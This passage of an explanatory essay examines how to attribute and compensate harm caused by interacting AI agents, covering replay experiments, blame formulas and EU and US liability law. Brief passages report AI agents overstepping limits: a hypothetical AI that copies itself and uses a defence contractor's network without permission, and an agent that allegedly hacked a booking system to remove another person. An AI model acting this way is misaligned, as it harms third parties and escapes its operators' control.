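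Replay also has practical limits, even when one operator controls everything. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of agents. To calculate Shapley shares, an investigator would have to test up to 16 combinations of agents for a four-agent system and up to 1,024 for a ten-agent system. Running each combination five times could require more than 5,000 runs for the ten-agent system.

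It may also be impossible to restore the original situation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs. A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but for 9 of the 24 they behaved differently from the original run. When tools failed more often, this happened for 20 states.

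The saved state had left out the simulation's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp included it, every replay matched. Their test involved no language model, and the mismatched replays still reached the same final outcomes, so it isn't known how much such errors affect real agents. But the test shows that consistent replays can all be wrong in the same way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) similarly notes that averaging more replays can't generally remove a systematic error.

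Language models also add randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a model on a provider's servers can give different answers even at its least random setting, partly because the calculation depends on how many other requests the server is processing. A model on the investigator's own computer can replay a run exactly if it handles one request at a time from a fixed random seed. Most companies rent their models, so they can usually say only that a change makes an outcome more or less likely.

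Canale and Soulis largely avoided this problem by choosing failures that recurred when they reran them. Investigators can't select real incidents this way, and those incidents may be as unstable as the disputed hiring decisions that Gao and Jiang reran.

Replaying the applicant's whole case would also require all four companies to restore their agents' old versions and instructions, and D to restore its register. Any of them could refuse, or might already have deleted what the others need. METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's deactivated research model.

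Testing a single decision is easier. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before a decision fixed, changes only what the model sees at that point, and compares several answers with and without the change. C could do this alone by showing its agent the same application with "confirmed", "not confirmed" and "could not tell". This would show how much D's answer affected C's agent, but not what B's agent would have done with a different result.

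### From cause to blame

Suppose the investigator overcomes all these difficulties and finds that the applicant would have passed if either D's lookup or C's rule had been different. Each is then a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2, but this still doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong.

What an agent or its operator knew is one missing element. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting:

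degree of blame = sum over all situations considered possible of (probability × degree of responsibility)

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets but nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the overload example, suppose an agent had good reason to think there was a 90 per cent chance that only one other agent was active and a 10 per cent chance that three were. The service would have coped with only one other agent, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05, although its degree of responsibility for the crash is 1/2.

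An operator could lower its degree of blame by not finding out what its agents might do. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest that it may be better to base blame on what someone should have known. Even then, the formula can't determine whether C should have asked D what "not confirmed" meant. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

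Duties are also missing. *AUDITA* separates four findings that a single verdict would merge: whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. For example, an agent that exceeded its limit of 25 requests after the service had already crashed breached its duty but did not contribute to the crash, while an agent that stayed within its limit may have contributed to a crash without breaching its duty.

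*AUDITA* tested this approach on a team of six agents that solved maths problems. Three agents each worked out an answer, one had a duty to combine the answers correctly, and the other two planned and checked the work. In at least 95 per cent of the incidents, an agent that had made a mistake and the agent that combined the answers were jointly responsible, so a method that names only one agent would get nearly all of these incidents wrong. *AUDITA* had a much smaller error (0.159) than a language model acting as judge (0.589), and a somewhat smaller one than Shapley shares (0.223). But the verdicts treated as correct in this test came from the same theory of responsibility that *AUDITA* uses, which favours it. The results show that the method applies that theory well, but they don't show whether a court or the public would agree with its verdicts.

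The verdicts also depended heavily on the agents' duties. Changing only the standard of conduct, while keeping the causal facts the same, changed the finding of who was culpable in about 70 per cent of cases. In the applicant's case, C contributed to the rejection but breached no duty if it only had to follow its specification. If it had a duty to send unconfirmed degrees to a person, the same log would prove a breach. Attribution methods cannot supply that duty, so it has to come from a law, a contract or a standard.

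## Liability when harm cannot be traced to one company

A court hearing a compensation claim has to decide who pays, even if nobody can show which agent caused the harm. It can sometimes presume a fact that the victim cannot prove, or make one company pay for a loss that several caused.

The EU has just extended both of these methods to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable without fault, so a victim has to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. No court has interpreted it yet, so its effect on interacting agents is still partly uncertain.

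### A heating failure

Suppose an 82-year-old woman asks company E's home assistant to keep her heating bill down. The assistant passes the task to company F's heating agent, which requests tonight's electricity price from company G's energy agent. G's data feed is down, so its agent returns "no price". F's agent treats a missing price as too high and switches off the heating on a freezing night.

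The agents make the same mistake in two variants of this case. In one, the woman is asleep at home and is hospitalised with hypothermia, at a cost of €100,000. In the other, she has let the house to holidaymakers, who wake up cold but unharmed, leave, and get their €3,000 back.

All three agents are probably products under the directive. Software counts whether it runs in the woman's home or on a company's servers, and whoever provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so G might argue that it only supplies prices, and that it supplied none that night.

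A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, the court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it, including connected products. The directive gives a smart home as an example. F therefore can't defend its agent by showing that the agent worked well in isolation. Every data feed fails sometimes, and F could have checked what its agent would do when that happened. F can't blame the agent's autonomy either, because a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

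F's liability for defects in G's agent depends on how the agents were connected. If F built G's service into its product, G's agent is a component and F is liable for both agents. If F's agent found G's by itself, F may be liable only for its own agent, because a manufacturer does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. The distinction makes little difference here, since F's agent was probably defective anyway. It would matter if the only defective agent were one that another agent had chosen, because the victim would then have to find the chosen agent's manufacturer.

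### Evidence and presumptions

The woman knows only that the heating went off. Under Article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies she has sued to disclose the relevant evidence they have. They may have to compile it and present it in a form she can understand, though the court can protect trade secrets.

This duty to disclose evidence applies only to defendants. National law determines whether anyone else must disclose it, so she may have to sue E to learn about F, and then F to learn about G. She has three years to sue, starting only when she knows, or should know, which company is liable. In most cases, her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market.

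Article 10 helps if the evidence is still incomplete. The company can try to disprove anything the court presumes.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| F fails to disclose relevant evidence | F's agent was defective |
| F's agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | F's agent was defective |
| F's agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | F's agent was defective |
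| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The second presumption also covers a product that can't record its operation although the law requires it to, so a missing log counts against the company that should have kept it. This gives companies an incentive to keep records, but a limited one, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. A home heating agent is probably not a high-risk system. If F keeps no log and no law requires one, F has nothing to disclose. The woman would then depend mainly on the last presumption, and therefore on how readily judges accept that her difficulties are excessive. At least she would not have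 to explain how the AI system works.

If F and G are both liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so she can recover the whole €100,000 from either. What F owes her isn't reduced if somebody else contributed to the harm, so she doesn't have to establish anyone's share. If F pays the full amount, it could then claim part of it back from G.

### When the loss is only financial

None of this helps with the €3,000, because the directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of the damage it covers. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Lost income counts if it results from one of these. If the pipes had frozen and burst, the woman could probably have claimed for the pipes and for the rent she lost during repairs.

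Lawmakers have reason to be cautious about such losses. One wrong electricity price could cost thousands of people money at once, far more in total than the company could have expected. But the exclusion rules out claims for much of the harm that interacting agents seem likely to cause. The rejected job applicant couldn't claim for the lost chance of a salary, and discrimination by itself doesn't count either. Companies can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't use it against OpenAI.

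These victims need a contract or a claim under national law, where they usually have to prove that somebody was careless. The result may then depend on the country, because French courts compensate purely financial losses fairly readily, while German courts generally don't unless there is a contract. A court would also have to estimate how likely the applicant would have been to get the job if she had reached the shortlist.

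### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims. It would have covered any loss that national law compensates, and companies could have used it too. A court could have ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim had first tried to get the evidence from the defendant, the court could also have ordered a company she had not sued to disclose it. If she proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's behaviour. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

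The applicant could then have sued company B, the recruiter, and asked the court for the logs of company C, whose agent rejected her. But she would still have had to prove that C, or company D with its credential checker, had breached a duty. The proposal made it easier to prove what caused a loss but not to prove fault, which is harder in her case.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that a commissioner defended this decision in a debate on 22 October 2026. He said that national governments had been reluctant and that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines punish companies without compensating victims.

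*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The centre-right is not united, though. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute lists the German conservative Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law after the recent agent incidents.

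Benifei's point seems right, and Kokalari's reply doesn't answer it, because a fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities. Van Sparrentak's addition also matters. Under the product rules, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The same case in the United States

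In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. To win a negligence claim, the woman would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm it could have foreseen. She would have a good case against F for the hypothermia. She could also usually obtain documents from companies she hadn't sued, which would make G easier to find than in the EU. But American courts, too, are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so she would probably have to rely on a contract to recover the rent. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the most general AI models, partly because it is flexible.

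Under product liability, she might not have to prove carelessness. But product liability developed around physical goods, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, and no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict-liability rule for AI products. Srinivasan (2026) adds that the rules on components assume the manufacturer chose the parts in advance. If F's agent picked G's agent that evening, a court would have to decide whether F had "assembled" a product from a part that nobody at F had chosen.

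Agency law makes an employer pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents the same way, in a post republished as TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard restatement of American agency law, does not think an AI agent is an agent in this sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes her description of it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, the company that deploys the tool usually pays only if the company was careless or the tool was defective. DeMott is probably right about current law, but Schneier is arguing about what the law should be.

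A company can be an agent in the legal sense. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells recruitment software. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday could be liable too. In a similar American case, the applicant might be able to sue C directly, but only if C's agent had discriminated against her.

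Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the system caused harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan notes, the law doesn't settle which company is liable when several companies' systems interact, so each company can still argue that another's agent was to blame.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. In the heating case, for example, if F's agent runs on another company's model, the woman would have to show that the model, and not F's instructions, made the agent read "no price" as "too high". An article in Lawfare argues that negligence and product liability need only targeted adjustments. That is plausible for a single company's agent, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving which company caused the harm when several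 are involved.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. This makes records more important, because a lawsuit depends on what the plaintiff can prove. In Congress, the proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Another bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review). The AI AGENT Act may help victims as much as the CLAIM Act, because a right to sue is of little use if they can't find out whose agent acted.

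### What counts as one agent

The heating case assumes that each company has one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder hypothetical case, set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy of Claude that approved one of the changes.

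Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible person, and "thick" identity, which tells agents apart by their lasting goals. Compensation from people and companies requires only thin identity. Even that is hard to establish, because anyone who uses agents risks being sued and so has a reason to make the agents' actions hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves when no person could reasonably have prevented the harm.

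*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identified people would own. It could hold property and be sued. Its official actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court could take damages from its assets without working out which copy of an agent had acted. Changes of ownership would go on a public record.

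The proposal would add little in the heating case, where every agent is already linked to a known company. It is more useful for agents that nobody claims, although an owner could leave an A-corp with too little money to pay its victims, as people do with ordinary shell companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also takes company law as a model for groups of agents, because company law makes the firm liable instead of its individual employees, but E, F and G never agreed to form a firm.

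### Who should pay

Suppose a court finds F 60 per cent responsible for the hypothermia, G 30 per cent and E 10 per cent, but G is bankrupt. The table shows how four rules would divide the €100,000.

| Rule | What the woman receives | Who bears G's €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | €100,000 from E or F | E, F or both |
| Liability by share | €60,000 from F and €10,000 from E | The woman |
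| Liability of the deployer | €100,000, if F counts as the deployer | F |
| Compensation fund | Whatever the fund pays for such injuries | Every company that pays into the fund |

The best argument for joint liability is that the companies, unlike the person harmed, could have protected themselves. They chose to connect their systems, and they could have bought insurance or agreed in advance who would pay. The main objection is that E might have to pay €100,000 for a 10 per cent contribution to the harm. E could claim €60,000 back from F, but only if it could prove F's part. Any company with enough money to be worth suing therefore has a good reason to keep logs and to demand them from its partners. A company with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit, so its records may be the ones that are missing.

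Under liability by share, no company has to pay for another's mistake. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault this way between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. But somebody has to establish the shares. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests judging a developer by how its AI system was built to behave when deployed, and a user by what they did with it. This test is easier to apply to one developer and one user than to three companies whose agents influenced one another. If the shares remain uncertain, the rule rewards poor records, because a company may pay less if nobody can reconstruct what its agent did.

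People may also assign the shares inconsistently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the system, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system, and then assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user.

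In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI system, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since everyone else's share grows when one party drops out. After allowing for that, the shift remained in 27 per cent of the answers. Participants answered a survey individually, without hearing evidence or deliberating as a jury would, but the result is still a reason not to treat percentages of fault as measurements. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Participants rarely changed their findings when they learned what such rules would cost each side, so they probably wouldn't manipulate the percentages to avoid the rule's effect. However, joint liability would not fully protect victims, because they would still lose whatever share the jury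 assigned to them.

Making the deployer liable gives the victim someone to sue. If company A were liable for everyone who worked on its vacancy, the rejected applicant could claim from the employer she applied to, even if she had never heard of C or D. Some lawyers would go further and make this liability strict. An expert in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* compares AI to a tiger, whose owner pays if it bites someone, however careful the owner was.

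But the deployer may be the party least able to prevent the harm, and it may be a consumer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. It seems harsh to hold him strictly liable, like the owner of a tiger. In the heating case, the woman arguably deployed E's assistant herself, so a strict version of the rule could leave her with no one to sue. Among companies, though, the rule encourages better records. A deployer that has to pay first will want its suppliers' logs so that it can recover the money, and it can require them by contract.

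A compensation fund can pay victims without proof of who caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is funded by an excise tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that a vaccine caused the injury. Operators of nuclear power plants similarly pay into a common insurance pool. The EU directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

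If careful and careless companies pay the same into a compensation fund, the fund does little to prevent harm. It also gives companies little reason to keep records, since victims can be paid without them. Ordinary liability insurance can do better if insurers charge less to companies with good logs, or refuse to cover those without them. But insurers can set such prices only if they know which records reduce losses or make them easier to recover, and so far they have had few claims to learn from.

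Of the four rules, joint liability would probably do the most to compensate victims and encourage companies to keep records, especially if courts also presume a defect when a company can't produce a log. The EU directive combines joint liability with this presumption, but only for the types of damage it covers, such as physical injury, and only where another law requires the log. Srinivasan would add such a requirement whenever one company's agent hands a task to another's. The record would include the instructions, the output and the developer of the agent that acted. She also suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In the heating case, that would probably be E, which could rebut the presumption with records indicating that F was responsible. Companies might respond by designing their agents so that none appeared to coordinate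 anything.
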